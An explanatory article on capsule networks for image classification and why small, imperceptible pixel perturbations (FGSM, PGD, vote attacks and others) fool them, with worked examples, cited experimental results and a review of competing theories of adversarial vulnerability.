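# Why capsule networks can be fooled by image changes that people cannot see

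## What are capsule networks and adversarial inputs?

A capsule network is an artificial neural network, used mostly to classify images, whose neurons work in small groups called capsules. Each capsule outputs a vector (a list of numbers that has a length and a direction), whereas an ordinary neuron outputs a single number. Capsules that have detected parts of an object then vote on which object is present. Most later capsule networks are variations on the design in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017).

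An adversarial input is an image that someone has altered so slightly that people see little or no difference, but a classifier that labeled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Ordinary image classifiers are easy to fool this way, and some researchers hoped capsule networks would be harder to fool.

### Convolutional networks and the arrangement of parts

A computer stores a grey image as a table of numbers from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a colour image as three such tables. An image classifier is a long formula that turns those numbers into one score per class, using many adjustable values called weights. During training, a program compares the scores with the correct answer and computes a loss, a number that grows as the scores get worse. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts every weight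 slightly in the direction that lowers it. An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixels instead of the weights, and most of the attacks described below work this way.

For most of the 2010s, the standard image classifier was the convolutional network. It slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image, and each kernel responds wherever it meets a certain pattern, such as an edge or a corner. Because the same kernel covers the whole image, the network can detect a pattern anywhere after learning it in one place. Many convolutional networks then apply max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. Pooling makes the network tolerant of small shifts but discards the pattern's exact position. The usual example of this problem is a face in which the mouth and one eye have changed places. Every part of a face is present, so a network that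 detects the parts but loses their positions has little basis for rejecting it.

Sabour and colleagues also criticized how convolutional networks handle changes in viewpoint. Convolution copes with an object that moves sideways, but to handle rotation, scaling and skew, a network needs either more copies of its detectors or more training images. The number it needs grows exponentially with the number of ways the view can vary.

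Capsules are meant to deal with both problems by recording each part's pose (its position, size and orientation). Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) explain in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* that this should help because a change of viewpoint affects the pixels in complicated ways but has a simple, linear effect on the pose. Suppose one capsule has detected a nose and another a mouth. The network can multiply the nose's pose by a fixed matrix to predict the pose of the face, and use another matrix to do the same from the mouth. In a real face the two predictions agree. They still agree if the face tilts, because both predictions tilt with it, but they disagree if someone has moved the mouth to the forehead. Since a pose consists of many numbers, several predictions are unlikely to agree closely by chance, so the network can treat agreement as evidence that the whole object is there.

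Noses and mouths are only illustrations here. Training determines what each capsule represents, without anyone specifying it in advance, and this need not match any part that a person would name.

### The network of 2017, step by step

Sabour and colleagues' main network has three layers. They built it for MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

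The first layer is an ordinary convolutional layer with 256 kernels of 9×9 pixels, which sets negative responses to zero. The second layer holds the primary capsules. It is another convolution, but the network groups its outputs into vectors of eight numbers. Each vector is a capsule, and there are 32 capsules at each position of a 6×6 grid, or 1,152 in all. Up to this point, the network differs from an ordinary convolutional network in little more than this grouping. The third layer holds ten output capsules, one per digit, each a vector of 16 numbers. The length of an output capsule represents how likely its digit is to be in the image, and its direction describes how the digit looks. The network predicts the digit whose capsule is longest.

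Everything distinctive happens between the second layer and the third. Write $\mathbf{u}_i$ for the vector of primary capsule $i$. For each output capsule $j$, the network multiplies $\mathbf{u}_i$ by a learned matrix to get a vote:

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i} = \mathbf{W}_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

The vote is a prediction of what output capsule $j$ should look like, given what primary capsule $i$ has found. With 1,152 primary capsules and ten digits there are 11,520 votes for every image. The total input to an output capsule is a weighted sum of the votes for it:

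$$\mathbf{s}_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}$$

The weight $c_{ij}$ is the coupling coefficient. Votes that point in the same direction add up to a long vector, and votes that point in different directions largely cancel. The sum can have any length, so the network applies the squashing function to bring it below 1:

$$\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{n_j^2}{1+n_j^2}\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $n_j$ is the length of $\mathbf{s}_j$, and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a vector of length 1 that points the same way as $\mathbf{s}_j$. The direction stays the same, and the fraction sets the new length, which is close to 0 for short vectors and approaches 1 for long ones without reaching it. A length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01, a length of 1 becomes 0.5, and a length of 3 becomes 0.9.

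Dynamic routing finds the coupling coefficients. For each pair of capsules, the network keeps a running score $b_{ij}$, which starts at zero. It then goes through the following steps three times.

1. Turn the scores into coupling coefficients with the softmax function, $c_{ij} = \exp(b_{ij}) / \sum_k \exp(b_{ik})$. The coefficients of any one primary capsule are positive and sum to 1, so it has a fixed amount of influence to divide among the ten output capsules.
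2. Compute the weighted sums $\mathbf{s}_j$.
3. Squash them to get provisional output capsules $\mathbf{v}_j$.
4. Add to each score the scalar product of the vote and the provisional output, $b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j$. This product is large when both vectors are long and point the same way, and negative when they point in opposing directions.

In the first round every coefficient is 0.1, because all the scores are equal. If a primary capsule's vote for the digit 4 has a scalar product of 2 with the provisional "4" capsule, and its other nine votes have a product of zero, its coefficient for the 4 rises to about 0.45 in the second round. If the agreement stays the same, the coefficient reaches about 0.86 in the third round, and the other nine digits share the rest. A vote that agrees with the emerging output gains weight, which pulls the output closer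 to that vote and increases their agreement.

Sabour and colleagues chose three rounds by experiment. The scores had almost stopped changing by the fifth round, and more rounds tended to make the network fit its training images too closely.

The network stores the matrices $\mathbf{W}_{ij}$ but computes new coupling coefficients for every image, because the routing loop runs in use as well as in training, as *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) points out. Anyone who changes the image can therefore change both the votes and the weight each vote receives.

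### How the network learns

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The margin loss for digit $k$ is

$$L_k = T_k \max(0,\,0.9-\|\mathbf{v}_k\|)^2 + 0.5\,(1-T_k)\max(0,\,\|\mathbf{v}_k\|-0.1)^2$$

where $T_k$ is 1 if the digit is in the image and 0 if it is not. There is a penalty when the correct output capsule is shorter than 0.9 and when a wrong one is longer than 0.1. The factor 0.5 weakens the second penalty, which would otherwise shrink all ten capsules early in training. The network computes the loss for each digit separately, and the ten lengths do not have to sum to 1, so two capsules can be long at once if the image shows two digits.

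The reconstruction loss comes from an extra part of the network, the decoder. During training, every output capsule is set to zero except the one for the correct digit, and the decoder is trained to redraw the input image from that capsule's 16 numbers. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the redrawn image and the original, multiplied by 0.0005 so that it does not dominate the margin loss. It is meant to make the output capsule describe the digit's appearance (stroke thickness, slant, width) as well as identify the digit. Researchers later tried using the redrawn images to detect adversarial inputs.

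On MNIST the network misclassified 0.25% of test images, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with more than four times as many parameters. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from routing. Without the reconstruction loss, the error was 0.35% with three rounds of routing and 0.34% with one round, in which all votes count equally. Routing made more of a difference on images of two overlapping digits, where the error with the reconstruction loss was 7.5% with one round and 5.2% with three.

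Sabour and colleagues also tested whether the network coped with unfamiliar distortions. They trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on digits that varied only in position, apart from natural differences in handwriting, and stopped training the capsule network early so that the two had nearly the same accuracy (99.23% and 99.22%). On digits with small random rotations, stretches and skews, the capsule network scored 79% and the convolutional network 66%. These distortions were random, whereas an attacker searches for the change that does the most harm. A network can do well on average and still fail badly in the worst case, so these scores don't show that capsule networks resist attack.

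Natural images were harder for capsule networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, seven capsule networks together had an error of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on that set. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to the backgrounds, because a capsule network tends to account for everything in an image and these backgrounds vary too much for a network of reasonable size to do so.

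### Later capsule networks

Several later designs keep the votes but change how the network combines them. The survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) lists some faults in the 2017 design that the next one was meant to fix. Using a vector's length as a probability requires the squashing function, which has no deeper justification, and the measure of agreement barely distinguishes a good match from a very good one.

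In Hinton and colleagues' EM routing, each capsule has a 4×4 matrix for the object's pose and a separate number for the probability that the object is present. The network uses expectation-maximisation to find tight clusters among the votes. This standard statistical method alternates between assigning points to clusters and re-estimating the clusters.

*Self-Routing Capsule Networks* (Hahn, Pyeon and Kim, 2019) replaces routing by agreement with a small network attached to each capsule, which computes that capsule's coupling coefficients without repeated rounds.

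*DeepCaps* (Rajasegaran, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2019) addresses the difficulty of building deeper capsule networks. Stacking layers of the 2017 type takes a lot of computation, and with very many capsules the coupling coefficients become so small that the middle layers learn poorly. DeepCaps has 16 convolutional capsule layers and one fully connected capsule layer. It routes blocks of neighbouring capsules together and adds skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it.

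In the stacked capsule autoencoder, from *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (2019), object capsules predict the poses of their parts, which reverses the direction of prediction in earlier capsule networks. The model needs no repeated routing to process an image.

### What makes an input adversarial

Let $x$ be an image with the correct class $y$, and let $C(x)$ be the class that a network assigns to it. Suppose the network is right, so that $C(x)=y$. An adversarial input is an image $x+\delta$ for which

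$$C(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, a table of small positive and negative numbers to add to the pixels. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size the perturbation may have, and $\|\cdot\|_p$ is a way of measuring that size. Every pixel value in the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1, so that it is still a valid image.

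Two measures of size are common. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many values change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_k |\delta_k|$$

The $\ell_2$ norm, or Euclidean length, combines all the changes:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \delta_k^2}$$

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, which is about 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use. Their $\ell_2$ attacks had a budget of 1.0. A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 0.031 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.7, which is over the $\ell_2$ budget. A perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.0 might change every value by 0.018, or it might change only one value, from 0 to 1, which is far over the $\ell_\infty$ budget.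 Each budget therefore allows perturbations that the other rules out, and neither norm directly measures what a person notices.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the network's gradients, which in practice requires a copy of the network. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. An attacker without access to one network may also create adversarial inputs using another and rely on transfer, which means that the same images fool both networks. A targeted attack tries to produce a particular wrong class, such as classifying a 3 as an 8. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, so it is easier.

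### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method is the simplest white-box attack, and it takes a single step:

$$\delta = \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big)$$

In this formula, $f(x)$ is the network's scores, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether making that pixel brighter would raise or lower the loss. The attack uses only this sign and changes every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear over this short distance, no other perturbation within the same $\ell_\infty$ budget would raise it more.

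The loss usually curves, and one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),y))\big)$$

At each step, the attack computes a new gradient at the current altered image, moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$, and cuts any change that exceeds $\epsilon$ back to $\epsilon$. The basic iterative method works nearly the same way. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired wrong class and moves the pixels to lower the loss.

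Both formulas require a loss computed from class scores, but a capsule network outputs vector lengths. Gu and colleagues use the logarithm of each output capsule's length as its score. Softmax then converts these scores into each capsule's share of the total length, and the attack is designed to reduce the correct class's share.

Other attacks have no fixed budget and look for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) ran two white-box attacks of this type on capsule networks in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. The Carlini-Wagner attack is targeted and seeks the smallest perturbation that makes a chosen wrong class score higher than every other class, by a set margin if required. DeepFool is untargeted. It treats the boundaries between classes as if they were flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats this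 until the image crosses into another class.

They also used the boundary attack, a black-box method. It starts from a heavily altered image that the network misclassifies and takes random steps along the boundary between right and wrong answers, gradually moving closer to the original image. Their fourth attack computes a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors when added to many images.

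These experiments measure robustness in different ways. When the attacker has a fixed budget, the natural measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the attack. When the attack continues until it succeeds, robust accuracy would always be zero, so the size of the perturbation it needed is more informative. Some experiments instead report a fooling rate, the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds. These figures mean little without the name of the attack, because a network that withstands a crude single-step attack may still fail against one that refines the perturbation over a hundred steps.

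### The test images

Most experiments on capsule networks use a few public collections of small images. MNIST, which contains images of digits, is the easiest. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags. SVHN has colour photographs of house numbers, and the task is to name the digit. CIFAR-10 has 32×32-pixel colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Hinton and colleagues tested EM routing mainly on smallNORB, which has greyscale images of toys in only five classes, so random guessing is right 20% of the time.

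The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is the dataset closest to practical use. It contains photographs of road signs in 43 classes, and the capsule experiments use them at 32×32 pixels.

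## How does a tiny change in pixels make the wrong capsule win?

An adversarial perturbation fools a capsule network by changing the votes. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the attacker chooses the direction of each change so that the effects add up in the votes. Votes for the correct class stop agreeing, while votes for another class grow longer. Routing then gives the wrong class more weight, and its output capsule becomes the longest.

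Experiments on capsule networks support this description. It is less clear why training produces networks with this weakness. Researchers have proposed several explanations but tested them mostly on other kinds of network.

### How small changes add up

Take a single number in a single vote, such as the first of the 16 numbers in one primary capsule's vote for "cat". Over a short distance, this number depends on the pixels roughly linearly, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by about

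$$\sum_k g_k\,\delta_k$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of the number with respect to pixel value $k$. Suppose that, for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the gradients have an average size of 0.01 and the budget is 0.031. One pixel value can then move the number by only about 0.0003. But if the attacker gives every $\delta_k$ the same sign as $g_k$, all the terms are positive and the total is

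$$3{,}072 \times 0.031 \times 0.01 \approx 0.95$$

Random noise of the same size has far less effect. With random signs, most of the terms cancel, and if the gradients are all about equally large, the typical total is $\sqrt{3{,}072}\times 0.031\times 0.01$, or about 0.017. The gradient of 0.01 is an assumed value, but whatever its value, well-chosen signs have about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) the effect of random ones. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail on a well-chosen perturbation of the same size.

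The ratio is smaller in the 2017 network for digits. Two 9×9 convolutions in a row cover 17×17 pixels, so each primary capsule depends on 289 pixels and the ratio is 17. For CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues computed the primary capsules with an 18-layer residual network, a convolutional network with skip connections. With that many layers, a vote can depend on much more of the image.

Small changes add up a second time when the network combines the votes. Suppose the correct output capsule has a length of 0.9 and a rival has a length of 0.1, the values at which the margin loss reaches zero. Before squashing, the weighted sums of their votes had lengths of 3 and 1/3, so the attacker can make them equal by changing each length by about 1.33. Gu and colleagues' network has 1,024 primary capsules. If every vote has a weight of 0.1, the attacker can do this by shifting each vote about 0.013, against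 the direction of the correct class's output capsule for its votes and along the direction of the rival's for its own. Independent random shifts of 0.017 would change each length by only about 0.05.

The attacker can't push every vote in the ideal direction, though. This network computes 163,840 vote components (1,024 primary capsules, ten classes, 16 numbers per vote) from the same 3,072 pixel values, and a change that helps with one component may hurt with another. The figure of 0.95 is what an attacker could achieve by caring about one component and ignoring the rest. A real attack follows the gradient of the loss, which balances all these effects. To a first approximation, the weighted sum for output capsule $j$ changes by

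$$\Delta\mathbf{s}_j \approx \sum_i c_{ij}\,\Delta\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i} + \sum_i \Delta c_{ij}\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}$$

The first sum is the effect of the changed votes, and the second is the effect of the changed routing weights. In the last round, the squashing function can't change which capsule wins, because a longer sum always gives a longer output capsule.

### A worked example

The example below uses invented numbers and a network with only two classes, A and B. The network has three primary capsules, and each vote consists of two numbers instead of 16. The image belongs to class A.

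| Primary capsule | Vote for A, original image | Vote for A, altered image | Vote for B, original image | Vote for B, altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.6) | (1, 0.2) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, −0.6) | (0.4, −0.5) | (0.9, −0.1) |
| 3 | (0.9, −0.2) | (0.2, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.1) |

In the first round of routing, all the weights are 0.5, and the network correctly favours A for the original image. The weighted sum for A is (1.35, 0), which squashing shortens to a length of 0.65. The votes for B point in different directions, so their weighted sum is only (0.35, 0.1), and its squashed length is 0.12.

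For the altered image, the weighted sum for A is (0.45, 0), with a squashed length of 0.17. Two of the votes for A are still fairly long (0.64 and 0.67), but one points up and the other down, so they largely cancel. The votes for B now point almost the same way. Their weighted sum is (1.2, 0.1), with a squashed length of 0.59.

Routing then updates the weights. The altered vote of primary capsule 1 for A has a scalar product of about 0.07 with the provisional A capsule, and its vote for B has one of about 0.60 with the provisional B capsule. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.37 for A and 0.63 for B. The other two primary capsules also shift towards B. The lengths of the output capsules change as follows.

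| Round | A, original image | B, original image | A, altered image | B, altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.76 |

In both cases, routing extends the lead of the class that was ahead after the first round. Routing measures only how closely the votes agree, and here the attacker has made the votes for the wrong class agree more closely.

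The example works only if one perturbation can move all six votes in useful directions at once. This may not be possible, because all the votes depend on the same pixels. Only an experiment on a trained network can show whether it is.

### What happens to the votes in a trained network

Gu and colleagues did this experiment on CIFAR-10. Their measurements are easier to follow with one more formula. An output capsule points in the same direction as the weighted sum of its votes, so the length of that sum is

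$$n_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}\|\,\cos\theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the vote and the output capsule. An attacker who wants to shorten the capsule of the correct class can reduce the weights of its votes, shorten the votes, or turn them so that the cosines fall. A vote with a cosine of 1 contributes its full weighted length, a vote at a right angle to the output capsule contributes nothing, and a vote with a negative cosine makes the sum shorter.

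Gu and colleagues measured all three quantities. They trained a capsule network with dynamic routing to an accuracy of 92.8%, ran it on all the test images, and recorded every vote for the correct class. They sorted the votes by cosine into 100 bins from −1 to 1 and computed the average vote length and coupling coefficient in each bin. Then they attacked the images with projected gradient descent, which reduced the accuracy to 17.3%, and repeated the measurements.

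On the original images, most votes for the correct class had positive cosines. On the attacked images, the cosines were concentrated around zero, so most votes contributed almost nothing to the correct output capsule. Gu and colleagues also found that, under attack, the positive votes for the wrong class with the longest output capsule became longer and their coupling coefficients rose.

These results match the worked example in most respects. In both, the correct class loses because its votes no longer agree, and the wrong class gains longer votes and more weight. But the cosines for class A in the example are still between 0.45 and 0.89 after the attack, whereas the measured cosines were mostly near zero. Votes with 16 numbers can differ in many more directions than votes with two.

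Cosines near zero show that the votes no longer share a direction, which could happen without any single vote turning very far. The cosine compares each attacked vote with the attacked output capsule, which has also moved, so values near zero don't mean that the attack turned most votes by 90 degrees. If 1,024 votes of equal length point in random directions, their sum is typically only about 32 times as long as one vote, and nearly every vote is almost at a right angle to it.

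Measurements like these can't establish that the changed votes caused the error, because the changes might merely accompany it. A second attack by Gu and colleagues gives better evidence of a cause. It leaves out routing, averages the votes for each class with equal weights, and searches for a perturbation that makes this average favour a wrong class. Such perturbations also fool the complete network with routing, reducing its accuracy to 4.83%, which is lower than under the first attack. An attacker who targets only the votes can therefore control the output. The histograms also showed that, compared with the first attack, the correct class had more negative votes and fewer positive ones, while the votes that agreed best with the wrong output capsule became longer and gained more weight.

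These histograms describe one design on one dataset. They also pool the votes from all test images, so they don't show whether every successful attack works the same way. An attack might succeed on one image mainly by making the votes for the correct class agree less, and on another mainly by strengthening a rival class.

### An attack on a network without routing

The stacked capsule autoencoder has no routing loop, so testing it can show whether the weakness depends on one. A convolutional network first finds parts in the image, and a second stage combines the parts into objects. Each object capsule outputs a presence, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how likely its object is to be in the image. A simple clustering method then assigns a class based on which object capsules are active.

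Dai and Xiong (2020), in *An Evasion Attack against Stacked Capsule Autoencoder*, attacked this network by weakening the capsules that support the correct class. Their white-box attack begins by running the network on the original image and selecting the object capsules whose presence is above average. Training tends to associate different capsules with different classes, so the selected capsules are usually the ones that support the current answer. If $S$ is the set of selected capsules and $E_i$ is the presence of capsule $i$, the attack tries to reduce

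$$f(x+\delta)=\sum_{i\in S}E_i(x+\delta)$$

Dai and Xiong tried three ways of doing this. One takes repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient. Another darkens two pixels at a time, choosing pairs that weaken the selected capsules and strengthen the others. The third, and most effective, minimises $\|\delta\|_2+\alpha f(x+\delta)$ with a standard optimiser, and adjusts $\alpha$ to find the smallest perturbation that still causes an error. On the images of digits and clothing, they also kept the perturbation close to the object, because specks on a black background are easy to notice.

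They tested each method on 5,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets, with two versions of the final classifier. Success rates ranged from 90% to 100%, and the optimiser succeeded on every image. Its perturbations had an average $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.1 to 1.2 on MNIST, 1.4 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.8 to 1.0 on traffic signs.

The MNIST result is the most informative, because the network classified about 98% of unaltered digits correctly. Its accuracy was only about 63% on Fashion-MNIST and 56% to 60% on traffic signs, even though Dai and Xiong used only ten of the 43 traffic sign classes. A small change may be enough to fool a network that already makes so many mistakes.

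Capsule networks are supposed to recognise objects by the arrangement of their parts, but they have to compute this arrangement from the pixels. A perturbation can disturb that computation without moving any visible part of the object. Dai and Xiong didn't measure whether the disturbance begins in the convolutional network that finds the parts, in the stage that combines them, or in both.

### Why training leaves the network open to attack

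In ordinary images, the predictions from several parts rarely agree by chance. But an attacker searches through millions of possible perturbations for one that makes them agree on the wrong object, so the low probability of chance agreement no longer matters.

An adversarial perturbation also needn't resemble the changes in viewpoint that capsules are built to handle. It can move one part's computed pose up and another's down, which no rotation or shift of a real object would do.

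A tiny change in pixels can cause errors before the network forms any capsules. The primary capsules are grouped outputs of ordinary convolutional layers, and the grouping does not make those layers less sensitive to the pixels. If a perturbation changes the outputs, the vote matrices compute their predictions from a faulty description of the image.

The vote matrices can then enlarge the error. If a perturbation changes primary capsule $i$ by $\Delta\mathbf{u}_i$, the resulting change in its vote satisfies

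$$\|\Delta\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}\|\le\sigma_{ij}\,\|\Delta\mathbf{u}_i\|$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the largest singular value of $\mathbf{W}_{ij}$, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If $\sigma_{ij}$ is 5, a change of 0.1 in the primary capsule can become a change of 0.5 in the vote. Standard training of a capsule network puts no upper limit on this factor. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which is about networks that process both images and text, cites several earlier papers that link large singular values to adversarial vulnerability. It is reasonable to expect the same of vote matrices, but this evidence comes from networks without capsules. Large singular values aren't necessary for an attack in any case, since many small changes in the votes can add up to a large one.

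The loss does not correct this, because neither the margin loss nor the reconstruction loss has a term for how quickly the output changes when the pixels do. Suppose two capsule networks both give the correct class a length of 0.95 and every other class a length of 0.05 on all training images. In the first network, these lengths barely change anywhere within the perturbation budget. In the second, changing each pixel by 0.01 makes a wrong class longer than the correct one. The margin loss is zero for both networks, so it does not favor the stable one. The reconstruction loss is also computed only on unaltered training images.

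All this explains why standard training permits vulnerable networks, but not why it so reliably produces them when a stable network would have an equally low loss. Researchers have been trying to answer that question for neural networks in general since about 2013. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) review the main theories in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and report that there is still no consensus.

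### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2015 that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. The calculation with 3,072 pixel values illustrates their argument. For a linear function with gradient $\mathbf{g}$, a perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can change the output by at most $\epsilon\sum_k|g_k|$, which grows with the number of pixels if the average gradient magnitude stays the same. In their theory, many inputs and a roughly linear response are enough to make a network vulnerable, without any special flaw.

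*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still presents the linear explanation as a leading account of the problem. But Salvatore and colleagues point out that it has trouble explaining why attacks with many small steps work better than attacks with a single step. If the loss were linear, the extra steps would gain nothing.

Gu and colleagues' results allow the same test on a capsule network. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 44.6% of the images after the single-step attack, but 17.3% after projected gradient descent with the same budget. So the network's loss is far from linear within that budget. Some of the curvature may come from routing, since the coupling coefficients depend on the votes through an exponential function.

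The linear theory still explains how thousands of tiny changes can have a large combined effect, but it can't be the whole explanation. In 2016, Tanay and Griffin proposed an alternative in which the boundary between two classes is tilted, so that it lies close to the images in directions along which ordinary images hardly vary. Training images provide little information about those directions, so the boundary can pass very near ordinary images without misclassifying them.

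### Do networks rely on fragile features?

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial inputs exploit patterns that help predict the class. They define a feature as any function of the image that correlates with the correct label. Some features, perhaps an animal's overall shape, survive every perturbation within the allowed size. Others are just as real in the data but so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. Training rewards accuracy, so a network will use both kinds. People don't notice the faint patterns, so the altered image looks the same to them.

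The main evidence comes from an experiment that Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. For each training image, the researchers pick a random class and perturb the image until a network assigns it to that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be altered until the network classifies it as a cat, and then labelled "cat" even though it still looks like a dog. The researchers then train a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

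The new network classified 62.0% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Since the random labels had nothing to do with the visible objects, the network can only have learned from the perturbations. These must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real cats. In a stricter version, each label was the next class in the list, so the visible objects consistently pointed to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 33.4%, still well above chance.

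However, Crawford and colleagues found that not all adversarial inputs are of this kind. They reasoned that networks with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, should learn mostly the same predictive features. A perturbation that changes such a feature should therefore affect the other networks too, and one that hardly affects them has probably exploited a quirk of the network under attack.

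They trained four more networks for comparison and attacked a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, 64.3% of the successful perturbations had little effect on the other four networks (less than a tenth of the typical difference between real images of the two classes). The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

They also constructed perturbations specifically to leave the other networks unaffected. Small image changes often undid these perturbations. After a random crop, flip, small rotation or change of colour, the attacked network returned to the correct class for 85.7% of them, compared with 4.5% for ordinary adversarial inputs. When they repeated the training experiment with these perturbations, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 11.3% in the version with random labels and 7.8% in the stricter one, about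 what guessing would achieve.

The theory of fragile features seems right about most attacks with a large budget and wrong about many with a very small one. Gu and colleagues' budget of 0.031 is almost exactly 8/255. If capsule networks resemble residual networks in this respect, the perturbations in their experiment mostly changed predictive features that the convolutional layers had learned. This is plausible because those layers were a residual network, but neither group tested it. The odd training experiment would also work with perturbations made for a capsule network, and it would show directly whether they contain predictive patterns.

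*Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (Gu, 2022), a doctoral thesis that covers capsule networks, similarly attributes adversarial vulnerability to the difference between the visual features that networks use and those that people use. The vote histograms are compatible with this explanation but don't test it, because they show how the votes change but not what kind of pattern in the pixels changed them.

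Two papers from 2025 add a possible mechanism. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons, which researchers call superposition. The features then interfere with each other. Suppose that feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, a vector of length 1. A later layer that reads feature $j$ receives

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$$

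The sum is interference from features whose directions overlap with that of feature $j$. In ordinary images, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that an attacker can activate combinations of features that natural images never produce. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from its experiments that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial inputs.

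This might apply to capsules, because a primary capsule in the 2017 network has only eight numbers. If training makes it respond to more than eight patterns, some of the patterns' directions must overlap, and a perturbation could combine several irrelevant patterns to imitate a relevant one. This is an inference from the size of the capsules, since both papers studied other networks.

### Does high-dimensional space make the problem unavoidable?

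Some theories blame the number of pixels more than the way networks learn. In a space with very many dimensions, most points inside a region can be close to its boundary. Shafahi and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examine in detail. Treat each image as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, and suppose that a classifier assigns class $i$ to less than half of this cube. Then a random image from class $i$ is either misclassified already or has an adversarial version within an $\ell_2$ distance of $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least

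$$1-U_i\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

Here $U_i$ is the highest density of class $i$ images anywhere in the cube. If these images were spread evenly over the whole cube, $U_i$ would be 1, and a budget of 1.0 would give a probability of at least 99.3%. The theorem holds for any classifier, so it would apply to capsule networks without further experiments.

But real images aren't spread evenly. Almost every point in the cube looks like random noise, and images of cats occupy a tiny part of it. Their density there must be enormous, and if $U_i$ is large enough, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked this by shrinking high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixels but kept the content the same. The space each class occupied shrank exponentially as the number of pixels grew, which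 contradicts the assumption behind most theorems of this type.

Their attacks still became easier at higher resolutions, on a range of network designs. Targeted attacks needed only slightly larger perturbations than untargeted ones, and the difference narrowed as the resolution rose. So the number of pixels matters in practice, even though the theorems don't explain why. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether the cause is the geometry together with the distribution of real images, or the design of the networks.

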